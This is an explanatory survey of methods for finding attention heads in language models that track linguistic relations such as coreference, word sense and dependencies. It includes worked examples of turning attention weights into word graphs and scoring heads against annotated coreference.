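# Identifying attention heads that encode coreference, word sense and other linguistic relations in language models

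## Attention heads, linguistic relations and what it means for a head to encode one

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. For each word in a text, a head computes how much to draw on the other words, then combines information from them in those proportions. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Training adjusts their parameters to improve the model's text predictions, without assigning any head a particular function. Yet some heads learn to link words that a linguist would also link, such as a pronoun and the name it stands for. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and observed that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

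Researchers look for such heads to explain what a model does with a text, to check it, and sometimes to correct it. Spanish, for example, often drops pronouns, so a system that translates "dice" into English has to choose between "he says" and "she says". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a newspaper article about a female professor in which machine translation chose "he". If an identifiable head carries the link back to the professor, its attention could show whether the error arose in finding the right person or at a later step. Researchers have also corrected models on a small scale. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tuned one head to attend more strongly along a pronoun relation. Accuracy on a pronoun translation test rose by 2.7 percentage points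 from 83.1%, and general translation quality barely changed.

### What one head computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so anyone who wants links between whole words has to merge the pieces first. The model gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer, often thousands now). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically between 12 and 96. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network. Both add their output to the token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

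The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention moves information between tokens. So if a model uses the fact that "she" means Mary, some head or chain of heads must bring information from the two words together, which is why people look for heads that encode such relations.

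Take a head at work on token $i$, whose current vector is $x_i$. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query stands for what token $i$ matches with, the key for what token $j$ offers to be matched, and the value for what $j$ passes on. The head scores each pair of tokens with a dot product (multiply the query and the key entry by entry, then add up) and converts the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

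$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from any one token sum to 1. When the weight is large, researchers say that $i$ attends to $j$.

Suppose the text so far is "Mary left because she", with one token per word. At "she", a head computes scores of 3 for "Mary", 1 for "left", 0 for "because" and 1 for "she". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 26.5. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.76, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.10, so "Mary", which scores two points higher than "left", gets about seven times as much weight.

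This steepness is the reason for dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of length 64, which would give the raw scores a standard deviation of 8. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix converts the result back to the length of $x_i$:

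$$o_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

The model adds $o_i$, along with the outputs of the layer's other heads, to the running representation of token $i$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these formulas have two separate parts. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, and so where the head reads from. The value and output matrices determine what the head moves from there into token $i$'s vector. As a thought experiment, they run a model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the simplified models they studied, which had attention but no feed-forward networks, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

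Attention weights show only the query-key side of a head. Two heads could both give "Mary" a weight of 0.76 from "she", while one copies who the person is and the other copies only that the word is feminine and singular. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads like the second, which copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words and so help a model choose pronouns and verb forms. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the output-value side "the opaque half" because the individual numbers in a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

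A large attention weight can also contribute little to a head's output, because weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a weight of 0.9 on a small vector may contribute less than a weight of 0.1 on a large one. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Google model from 2018 with 12 layers of 12 heads, in *What Does BERT Look At?* They found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates passages of text, and estimated from gradients that changing this attention would hardly affect BERT's output. They guess that the marker serves as a default target when a head's usual function doesn't apply.

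At the very bottom of the model, the vector at "Mary" represents only that word. In later layers, a token's vector may also contain information about neighbouring words, so a head in a late layer can pick up a name by attending to the comma after it.

### Encoder and decoder models

In an encoder model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, each token attends in both directions. In a decoder model, such as GPT-2, Pythia or Qwen, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most current large language models are decoders.

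What a head can be expected to do depends on whether it is in an encoder or a decoder. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the pair "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "too wide". An encoder can use "tired" when it builds the representation of "it". A decoder has no access to the words after "it" at that point, so splitting attention between "chicken" and "road" is about as well as a head can do.

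When a decoder generates a pronoun, it predicts it from its representation of the preceding token, so the attention that bears on the choice starts one position before the pronoun. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes two heads in layer 23, heads 12 and 13 (L23H12 and L23H13), that attend to the candidate antecedents of a pronoun the model is about to produce. Someone who looked only at attention from pronouns already in the text could miss such heads.

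Much of the early work on linguistic heads used BERT, an encoder. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) left that work out of their survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, because they consider many of its conclusions outdated. The gap between encoders and decoders may be narrower than this suggests, since Ferrando and colleagues, whose primer also focuses on decoders, consider most of its insights relevant to encoders too.

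### The linguistic relations

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing. In "Mary left because she was tired", "Mary" and "she" are mentions of one person, and "Mary" is the antecedent of "she", meaning an earlier mention of the same thing. Mentions can be names or descriptions as well as pronouns. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a text calls one woman "Victoria Chen", "her" and "the 38-year-old". Some pronouns have no antecedent, such as the "it" in "it is raining", which refers to nothing.

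A word sense is one of the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "The marinated lamb was delicious", "lamb" means the meat, not the animal. Linguists call this kind of ambiguity polysemy. Haber and Poesio (2024) define it in *Polysemy* as one word having several distinct but related interpretations.

Word sense is an awkward fit for attention heads because it is a property of one word, such as "lamb" in the sense of meat, whereas an attention weight connects two positions. A head can instead link "lamb" to a cue that settles which sense is meant, such as "marinated". The researcher has to decide what counts as the cue, and there are often several candidates. In "We ate the marinated lamb with mint sauce", the expressions "ate", "marinated" and "mint sauce" all point to meat, so a head that does not attend to "marinated" may be using "ate" instead. Word order also limits the possible links in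 a decoder. In "The lamb was marinated", "lamb" cannot attend to "marinated" because the cue comes later, so any link has to run from "marinated" or a later token back to "lamb".

Semantic roles are the parts that words play in an event, or "Who did what to whom" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2015). In "XYZ Corporation bought the stock", the company is the buyer and the stock is the thing bought. The roles stay the same in "the purchase of the stock by XYZ Corporation", although a noun has replaced the verb and the company is no longer the subject. So a head that always links a verb to its grammatical subject encodes a narrower relation than a semantic role.

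Bridging links a new thing to a different thing already in the text, as in "They liked the house, but the door was too narrow". Readers infer that the door belongs to that house because they know that houses have doors. Hou (2015) contrasts bridging with anaphora in the stricter sense, where a phrase refers back to the same entity. A head that links "she" to "Mary" and also "the door" to "the house" tracks something broader than coreference.

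### What "encodes" can mean

"This head encodes coreference" can stand for any of four claims:

- The head attends along the relation: mentions give much of their attention to their antecedents.
- The relation can be predicted from the head's weights: someone who sees only the numbers could work out which words corefer.
- The model gets worse at a task that needs coreference when researchers stop the head from attending that way.
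- The model gets better at such a task when researchers make the head attend that way more.

Maka and colleagues distinguish the first, third and fourth of these. They measure the head's average attention along the relation, then set the weight to 0.01 to see whether task performance falls, or to 0.99 to see whether it improves.

Prediction needs a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal values. Clark and colleagues built one for grammatical dependencies, using BERT's attention weights and nothing else:

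$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

The left side is the probability that word $j$ depends grammatically on word $i$. The sum runs over all heads $k$, and the probe learns two numbers per head, $w_k$ and $u_k$, one for each direction of attention. The probe can succeed even when no head attends strongly along the relation. For example, if a head reliably gives the right word 0.05 of its attention and every wrong word 0.01, the relation is easy to predict, even though most of the head's attention goes to a separator marker.

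Conversely, a head can attend along a relation even though its weights don't distinguish related words from unrelated ones and its output doesn't affect what the model does. Suppose a test consists of sentences like "Mary phoned Anna because she was lonely", in all of which the pronoun refers to the first name, and a head gives the first name 0.7 of the attention from every later word. Its average weight from pronoun to antecedent is 0.7, so it attends strongly along the relation. But "phoned" and "because" also give "Mary" 0.7, so the weights don't distinguish the pair that corefers from the pairs that don't. Suppose also that the head's output-value side turns every vector in these sentences into something close to zero. Changing the weight from "she" to "Mary" would then leave the model's translation or continuation of the sentence unchanged.

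Real heads can also fall short of encoding a relation, and redundancy is the usual suspected cause. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual decoder, Maka and colleagues found heads that attend strongly along a relation, but lowering or raising that attention made no significant difference to accuracy. They suspect that other heads perform the same function. If so, the model may still depend on the group, and finding no harm from changing one head is only weak evidence that the head is irrelevant.

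Either causal claim can also be true without the other. A model that already gets every test item right cannot improve, so a head it depends on may show no benefit from extra attention along the relation. A head that hardly attends along the relation may still improve the results when researchers increase its attention there. A drop in accuracy after such an increase is harder to interpret, because the extra weight on one token has to come from the others, and the head's usefulness may have depended on one of those.

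Each of the four claims can be true of a head that also does other things. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a decoder model, over passages from four novels. The census excluded attention to "sinks", tokens that absorb attention weight much as BERT's separator does, and sorted the rest by type of operation, such as reading nearby or distant content. For the median head, the leading operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. These operations are not linguistic relations, so the census doesn't directly measure how specialised a coreference head is, but it suggests that a head devoted to coreference alone is unlikely.

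## Turning attention weights into a graph over words

For a text of $n$ tokens, one head produces an $n \times n$ table of attention weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. A word graph, which keeps only the words and the links between them, is easier to compare with a linguist's annotation, but building one requires several choices, some of which limit which relations can appear.

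### Merging tokens into words

Annotators label words, whereas models read tokens. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the data that Clark and colleagues used, and several later studies adopted their way of putting the pieces back together. They add up the attention going to the pieces of a split word, since whatever goes to a piece goes to the word. They average the attention coming from the pieces, since each piece has a full unit of attention to give out. The weight from word $I$ to word $J$ is then

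$$W_{IJ} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J}\alpha_{ij}$$

where $|I|$ is the number of pieces in $I$. Each row still sums to 1. Adding up $W_{IJ}$ over every word $J$ takes in each token of the text exactly once, so every piece of $I$ contributes a total of 1, and the average of several ones is 1.

The weights below are an invented example for an encoder processing "Zelda said she won". In this example, the tokenizer splits "Zelda" into "Zel" and "da" and adds a separator at the end. Each row shows where one token's attention goes (the separator's row is omitted).

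| From | Zel | da | said | she | won | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| da | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| said | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| she | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| won | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The attention weights from "she" to "Zel" and "da" are 0.25 and 0.45, so the weight from "she" to "Zelda" is their sum, 0.70. In the other direction, the weights from "Zel" and "da" to "she" are 0.30 and 0.50, so the weight from "Zelda" to "she" is their average, 0.40.

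| From | Zelda | said | she | won | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| said | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| she | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| won | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, summed both the columns and the rows instead of averaging the rows, which would double every weight in the "Zelda" row. This can't change which word "Zelda" attends to most, but it can change a graph that compares weights from different rows, as it does in the spanning tree below.

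Averaging also has a drawback in a decoder, which hasn't yet processed "da" when it computes the attention from "Zel". That attention may therefore reflect another word that starts the same way. Using only the last piece's row avoids this, and that row already sums to 1.

### Special tokens and the first token

"Said" and "won" each give 0.70 of their attention to the separator, which is realistic for BERT's middle layers. In layer 8, head 10 (8-10), Clark and colleagues found that direct objects attend to their verbs while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, so a large separator weight in that head is a sign that the relation is absent.

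Researchers usually delete the rows and columns of special tokens. The "said" row then sums to 0.30. Rescaling the rows to sum to 1 raises the link from "said" to "won" from 0.10 to 0.33, and the link from "won" to "said" from 0.12 to 0.40. Two words that mostly attended to the separator now look about as closely linked as "Zelda" and "she" did before rescaling. Leaving the rows as they are seems safer for relations that most words don't take part in, such as coreference. Rescaling makes no difference if one only needs to know which word each word attends to most, and Clark and colleagues report that ignoring special tokens barely changed the accuracy of most heads.

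Decoders have a related problem at the start of the text, where the first token often absorbs much of the weight. Some decoders put a start marker there, which a researcher can delete like any other special token. Without a marker, the first token may belong to a real word, as in "Zelda said she won", where it is part of the antecedent of "she". Deleting its column would remove the link the researcher is looking for, but keeping it may make every word look linked to "Zelda". The researcher can easily avoid this problem by putting a marker or an unrelated sentence before the text.

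The causal mask also inflates weights near the beginning of the text. The first token can only attend to itself, with weight 1. The second can attend to two tokens, so each gets 0.5 if the head spreads its attention evenly. A weight of 0.3 is slightly below an even split at the third token but 90 times an even split at the three-hundredth, which is a reason to compare each weight with an even split at its position.

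### Which way the edges point

An encoder gives two weights for each pair of words, one in each direction, and they can differ a lot, such as 0.70 from "she" to "Zelda" and 0.40 from "Zelda" to "she". In dependency grammar, every word except the root depends on one other word, called its governor, as "she" depends on "won". Clark and colleagues tested both directions for each grammatical relation. For all but one of the relations they list, the best results came from the dependent attending to its governor. They suggest this is because a dependent has only one governor, while a governor can have many dependents. Similar reasoning would favour reading coreference from the pronoun to its antecedent, since many later pronouns may refer to one name.

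A decoder gives only one usable weight per pair, from the later word to the earlier one, which makes the effects of grammar and word order hard to separate. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) measured attention from governors to dependents in a decoder, and had to discard every case where the dependent came second. Ten English stories yielded 1,428 coreference links and 2,804 links to a first argument (typically a subject), but only 315 to a second argument, probably because English objects tend to follow their verbs. Measuring attention from the object back to the verb would recover many of the lost cases, but it would test a different behaviour of the head.

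### Choosing the edges

Even after merging and deleting, every pair of words has some weight, so researchers need a rule for which pairs count as linked, and they mostly use one of three.

Keeping only the strongest link gives each word one edge, to the other word it attends to most. In the example, "Zelda" and "she" attend most to each other, and so do "said" and "won".

A threshold keeps every weight above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps only the two edges between "Zelda" and "she". Lowering it to 0.1 adds the two edges between "said" and "won", and raising it to 0.5 leaves only the edge from "she" to "Zelda".

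A maximum spanning tree connects all the words, without loops, using the edges with the largest total weight. For directed edges the standard method is the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm. Htut and colleagues let edges run from the attending word to the attended one and start from the root of the annotated sentence, here "said". The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Every word except the root takes its heaviest incoming edge. "Won" takes the one from "said" (0.10), "Zelda" the one from "she" (0.70), and "she" the one from "Zelda" (0.40).
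2. "Zelda" and "she" now form a loop that the root can't reach. The algorithm treats the loop as a single node and looks for the cheapest way in.
3. Entering at "Zelda" means replacing 0.70 with at most 0.06, a loss of 0.64. Entering at "she" means replacing 0.40 with 0.06, the weight from "won", a loss of 0.34. So it enters at "she".

In longer sentences the algorithm may have to repeat this for several loops. The three graphs for the example are:

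| Rule | Edges |
|---|---|
| Strongest link | Zelda → she, she → Zelda, said → won, won → said |
| Threshold of 0.3 | Zelda → she, she → Zelda |
| Spanning tree from "said" | said → won, won → she, she → Zelda |

A grammarian would link "said" to "Zelda", "said" to "won" and "won" to "she". The tree has two of these three links, if we ignore direction. Its third edge links "she" to "Zelda" and reflects coreference. Jian and Reddy (2022) warn in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* that a tree built from attention need not be syntactic, since an edge may be there because two words corefer or have similar meanings.

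The tree also doesn't show how weak some of its edges are. The edge from "won" to "she" has a weight of 0.06 but counts as much as the edge with a weight of 0.70. If the weight from "said" to "she" had been 0.07 instead of 0.04, the tree would have attached "she" to "said". If the rows for "Zel" and "da" had been summed instead of averaged, the weight from "Zelda" to "she" would have been 0.80, and the best tree would have run from "said" to "Zelda" to "she".

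### Which rule suits which relation

A spanning tree over $n$ words always has $n-1$ edges. This structure suits a dependency analysis, which is itself a tree over all the words, but not coreference, where mentions form clusters and most words belong to none. In the example, the tree must include "said" and "won" whether or not the head does anything at those words.

Keeping only each word's strongest link also gives every word an edge, but a researcher can choose which words to examine. The usual measure of antecedent accuracy therefore counts only annotated mentions. The method suits relations in which a word has one partner, such as a pronoun with a single antecedent, but does badly when a word has several. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, one head in the decoder Qwen3-1.7B spreads the attention of "them" over the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", with the most on "and" and "sister".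 Keeping only the strongest link would connect "them" to one of these four words and leave out "Mary".

A threshold allows a word to have no edges or several, which suits coreference, verbs with three or four participants, and ambiguous words with more than one disambiguating cue. Words joined directly or through a chain of edges form a connected component, and one can read each component of two or more mentions as a cluster. But a single false edge between two people's clusters merges them. Split attention is also a problem with a threshold. If a pronoun's attention weight is 0.35 on each of two earlier mentions of Mary, a cut-off of 0.3 keeps both edges and a cut-off of 0.4 keeps neither, even though 0.70 of the pronoun's attention is on the right person.

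### Two traps in decoder models

Many studies of encoders want a single undirected weight for each pair of words. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, multiply the attention matrix element by element with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped:

$$(A \circ A^\top)_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ji}$$

They liken the product to the joint probability that each of the two words attends to the other. In the example, the product is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 for "Zelda" and "she", and 0.012 for "said" and "won". The next largest is 0.0036, for "Zelda" and "said", so the undirected tree consists of these three edges. Two of the three again match the grammarian's edges, but they are not the same two as before.

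Under a causal mask, one of the two factors is always zero, so the product is zero for every pair of different words, whatever the head does. Every tree then has a total weight of zero, and a spanning-tree program may return one of them without reporting an error. If it breaks ties in favour of neighbouring words, the result could even get a respectable score, since many grammatical relations in English hold between neighbours.

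Ordinary matrix multiplication, $AA^\top$, doesn't produce these zeros, but it measures how much two words attend to the same words rather than to each other. If most tokens in a decoder attend to the first one, nearly every pair will look related. A better choice is the larger of the two weights between a pair of words, which *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) used for encoders. In a decoder, this is the later word's attention to the earlier one, because the mask sets the other weight to zero.

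The other mistake is to read the wrong row. A decoder chooses a pronoun at the token before it, so that token's row is the one to read for a head that helps select the pronoun. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the row for "at" in layer 23, head 12 (L23H12), one of the pronoun-selecting heads from *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, puts most weight on "Mary" and "sister". In L13H6, the relevant rows are those of the pronouns already in the text, where "he" attends to "John" and "her" to "Mary".

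A word graph from L23H12 would therefore contain edges from "at" to "Mary" and "sister". No coreference annotation lists "at" as a mention, so the head would get no credit for these edges. Researchers can study how a model interprets a pronoun by reading the pronoun's row, and how it selects one by reading the row of the token before and labelling that row with the pronoun that follows. It is best to read the preceding token's row before merging or deleting any tokens, because that token may be the last piece of a split word, whose row would be averaged with those of the other pieces, or a full stop that would be deleted as punctuation.

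### What spanning trees from single heads recovered

Between 2018 and 2021 several groups tested whether a single head's attention contains a full dependency tree. Htut and colleagues tested every head in the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 24 layers of 16 heads, on English sentences with annotated dependencies. Taking the strongest attention link worked well for individual relations. The best head of uncased BERT linked verbs and their objects 86.4% of the time, against 40.5% for a positional baseline that always guesses the most common distance and 12.9% for a BERT with random weights. For subjects the figures were 60.7%, 40.4% and 16.8%. The advantage over the positional baseline was small (84.0% against 78.7%) for adjectives and their nouns, which usually stand side by side.

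For full trees, most of the models beat a right-branching baseline, which links each word to its neighbour in a chain, but Htut and colleagues call the gap "not substantial". Their method also had an advantage over the baseline because it was given the correct root. RoBERTa did worse than the BERT models when edges came from the strongest link but better than all of them when edges came from spanning trees, so the ranking of models can depend on how one extracts the edges.

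Ravishankar and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, which has 144 heads, on 18 languages, using 1,000 parallel sentences per language. They scored each tree by the percentage of annotated links it recovered, ignoring direction. Their baseline links every pair of adjacent words.

| Language | Best single head | Adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 64 | 55 |
| Czech | 53 | 40 |
| German | 49 | 36 |
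| English | 47 | 36 |
| Chinese | 42 | 41 |
| French | 41 | 40 |

The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, and layer 10, head 8 (10-8) came first in seven of them, which is hard to attribute to chance. But each score comes from the best of 144 heads, selected on the same sentences used for scoring, and the baseline involved no such selection. A lead of one point, as in French or Chinese, is therefore little evidence of a real advantage. Training the model as a parser on these annotated sentences raised the best English head's score to 71. This suggests that attention can represent most of a dependency tree, but that ordinary training on text had not made it do so.

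Later work casts doubt on whether these scores measure what a model has learned about grammar. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, applied the same method to BERT and to small models of their own. BERT's best head scored 45.1, while a model with 9 million parameters, less than a tenth of BERT's size, scored 45.5. Yet BERT's internal vectors held better grammatical information, since a probe recovered 82.0% of the labelled dependencies from them and only 63.3% from the small model's.

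The score also depends on the annotation scheme. Jian and Reddy built trees from BERT's attention, averaged over all the heads in layer 10, and recovered 44.3% of the links under the most widely used scheme. Under a related scheme, in which function words such as "that" and "of" govern content words, the same trees scored 56.0%. They then replaced words in each sentence with others of the same grammatical category and averaged the attention over the variants. This raised the scores to 46.4% and 59.0%, presumably because links that depend on particular words tend to cancel out. The procedure might therefore remove the links needed to study word sense.

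### Measuring the whole graph

Another line of work doesn't ask which words a head links, only what shape the graph has. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, introduced the approach because any single threshold is arbitrary, and moving it changes the graph. They vary the threshold and keep track of two things, the number of connected components and the number of independent loops. The second follows from the first:

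$$\text{loops} = \text{edges} - \text{words} + \text{components}$$

If we use the larger weight for each pair of words in the example, a threshold of 0.3 leaves one edge and three components. A threshold of 0.1 leaves two edges and two components. At 0.06, four edges connect all the words in a single loop, from "Zelda" to "she" to "won" to "said" and back to "Zelda".

Persistent homology records the thresholds at which such features appear and disappear. Each feature becomes a bar, which is longer if the feature survives over a wider range of thresholds. To compute the bars, Cherniavskii and colleagues turn weights into distances by subtracting them from 1. The four words start out separate and merge at distances of 0.30, 0.88 and 0.94, which gives three bars with a mean length of about 0.71. These lengths are the distances along the edges of a maximum spanning tree, so their mean summarizes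 the same kind of tree as before in a single number. The mean is low when the head concentrates its attention on the tree's edges.

These measures can help detect machine-generated text and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Kushnareva and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the measures from BERT's heads. It distinguished human text from the output of a small GPT-2 model with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for a BERT fully trained on the task. On product reviews and news written by other models of that period, both methods were only 60% to 64% accurate. Cherniavskii and colleagues used the measures to pick the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". With a selected group of RoBERTa heads, the method was right 88.9% of the time, about as often as people (88.6%). But selecting those heads required labelled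 pairs, and a vote among all 144 heads was right only 74.3% of the time.

Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, added two measures for English and Russian. The first is the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a word, and the second is whether every loop of more than three words has a shortcut across it (the loop in the example doesn't). They hoped shortcuts might reflect subject-verb-object triplets. Both measures improved the detection of unacceptable sentences when the models had no extra training for the task, but this doesn't establish that the shortcuts correspond to such triplets.

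Most recent work on decoders tries to detect hallucinations, meaning output unsupported by the facts or the source text. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, compute the total distance needed to attach every token of a response to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. A large total suggests that the response draws little on the prompt. Their score uses at most ten heads per model. For Mistral-7B, it was higher for a hallucinated answer than for a faithful one 96% of the time on one reading-comprehension set, but only 60% of the time on news summaries, where chance is 50%. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the graph changes from layer to layer, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, use a measure of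 curvature to find bottlenecks in the graph. They associate hallucination with tokens that attend mainly to themselves or spread their attention thinly over earlier text.

None of these measures can identify which relation a head encodes, because they ignore which word is which. Swapping the labels "she" and "won" in the example makes the head link "Zelda" to "won" with a weight of 0.70, but doesn't change the number of components, the loops or the bars. Kushnareva and colleagues saw this effect in practice when their features kept information about sentence length and grammatical depth but lost much of the information about meaning in the heads' outputs.

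A high score on sentences about pronouns doesn't show that a head links pronouns to their antecedents. In the tests by Cherniavskii and colleagues, RoBERTa's layer 9, head 5 was the best single head for sentence pairs about where a pronoun's antecedent may stand, with 90.3% accuracy. With the same measure, it was also the best head for subject-verb agreement, at 90.4%. The head may link pronouns to antecedents, or subjects to verbs, or its attention may become more diffuse when a sentence is ungrammatical. Telling these possibilities apart requires checking the individual edges against annotated pairs of words.

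## Scoring heads against annotated coreference

Coreference annotators mark the mentions in a text and group the ones that refer to the same thing. To score an attention head, a researcher can find the other word that each mention attends to most in that head and check whether that word belongs to an antecedent. The head's antecedent selection accuracy is the percentage of mentions for which it does.

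Attention links single words, while a mention may be a long phrase, so one word has to stand for each mention. Clark and colleagues take the main word of the phrase, such as "sister" in "her younger sister". (Linguists call this word the head of the phrase, a term unrelated to attention heads.) In symbols:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w \neq m} W_{mw} \in A(m)\Big]$$

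Here $M$ is the set of mentions that have an antecedent, $W_{mw}$ is the weight from the main word of mention $m$ to another word $w$, and $A(m)$ contains the main words of $m$'s antecedents. The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A mention counts as correct if it attends to any of its antecedents. For example, if a text contains "Mary", "she" and another "she", all referring to Mary, the second "she" counts as correct if it attends to the first.

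### A passage scored by hand

Take the passage "Lopez sued the bank. The lender said Lopez had misled it." It has five mentions. The two occurrences of "Lopez" refer to one person, and "the bank", "the lender" and "it" refer to one company. The first "Lopez" and "the bank" have no antecedent, which leaves three mentions to score. Suppose that a head in an encoder gives these weights:

| Mention | Strongest other word | Second strongest | Antecedents | Correct? |
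|---|---|---|---|---|
| lender | bank (0.40) | said (0.15) | bank | yes |
| Lopez (second) | Lopez (first) (0.55) | sued (0.10) | Lopez (first) | yes |
| it | misled (0.30) | lender (0.25) | bank, lender | no |

The accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. The measure considers only the word with the highest weight, so "it" counts as an error even if "bank" also receives a weight of 0.20, which would bring the total for the two antecedents of "it" to 0.45, more than "misled" receives. If only other mentions were accepted as candidates, "misled" would be discarded and the accuracy would rise to 100%. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same set of candidates.

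A score of 67% also means little until one knows what a simple rule would get. Clark and colleagues use three:

- Choose the nearest other mention.
- Choose the nearest other mention with the same main word.
- Choose the nearest mention with identical wording. If there is none, look for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person, and finally accept any mention.

On the passage about Lopez, looking only at earlier mentions, the rules give:

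| Rule | lender | Lopez (second) | it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | bank | lender (wrong) | Lopez (wrong) | 33% |
| Same main word | no match | Lopez | no match | 33% |
| Four steps | bank | Lopez | lender | 100% |

The four-step rule resolves "it" correctly because it skips "Lopez", a person, and stops at "the lender". The rule doesn't use any information about what lenders or banks are.

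### BERT's coreference head

In 2019, Clark and colleagues applied the test to all 144 heads of the base version of BERT. They used CoNLL-2012, a standard collection of texts with annotated coreference, and cut each document to 128 tokens to save memory. They report head 4 in layer 5 (5-4). The table gives its accuracy in percent for all mentions and for three types of mention. One type, nominals, consists of phrases built around a common noun, such as "the lender".

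| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Nominals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Four-step rule | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Layer 5, head 4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Neural coreference system | 83 | – | – | – |

The 2015 neural system's 83% is only roughly comparable with the head's 65%, because the system processed whole documents and identified mentions differently. The head's score is still striking because nobody had trained BERT on coreference.

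The head beats the nearest-mention baseline by 38 points, so it is not merely attending to the closest mention. It beats word matching by 13 points overall, but this lead varies a lot by mention type. For proper names it is only 6 points, so a head that just attended to earlier copies of the same word would do almost as well.

For pronouns, the head scores 64% and the word-matching rule 47%. The rule presumably does this well because texts repeat pronouns, and an earlier "she" often refers to the same woman. Since an earlier pronoun can count as a correct answer, a score of 64% doesn't mean that the head finds the person's name 64% of the time. Finding the name may require following several links. If each link were right 64% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of two would be right only 41% of the time.

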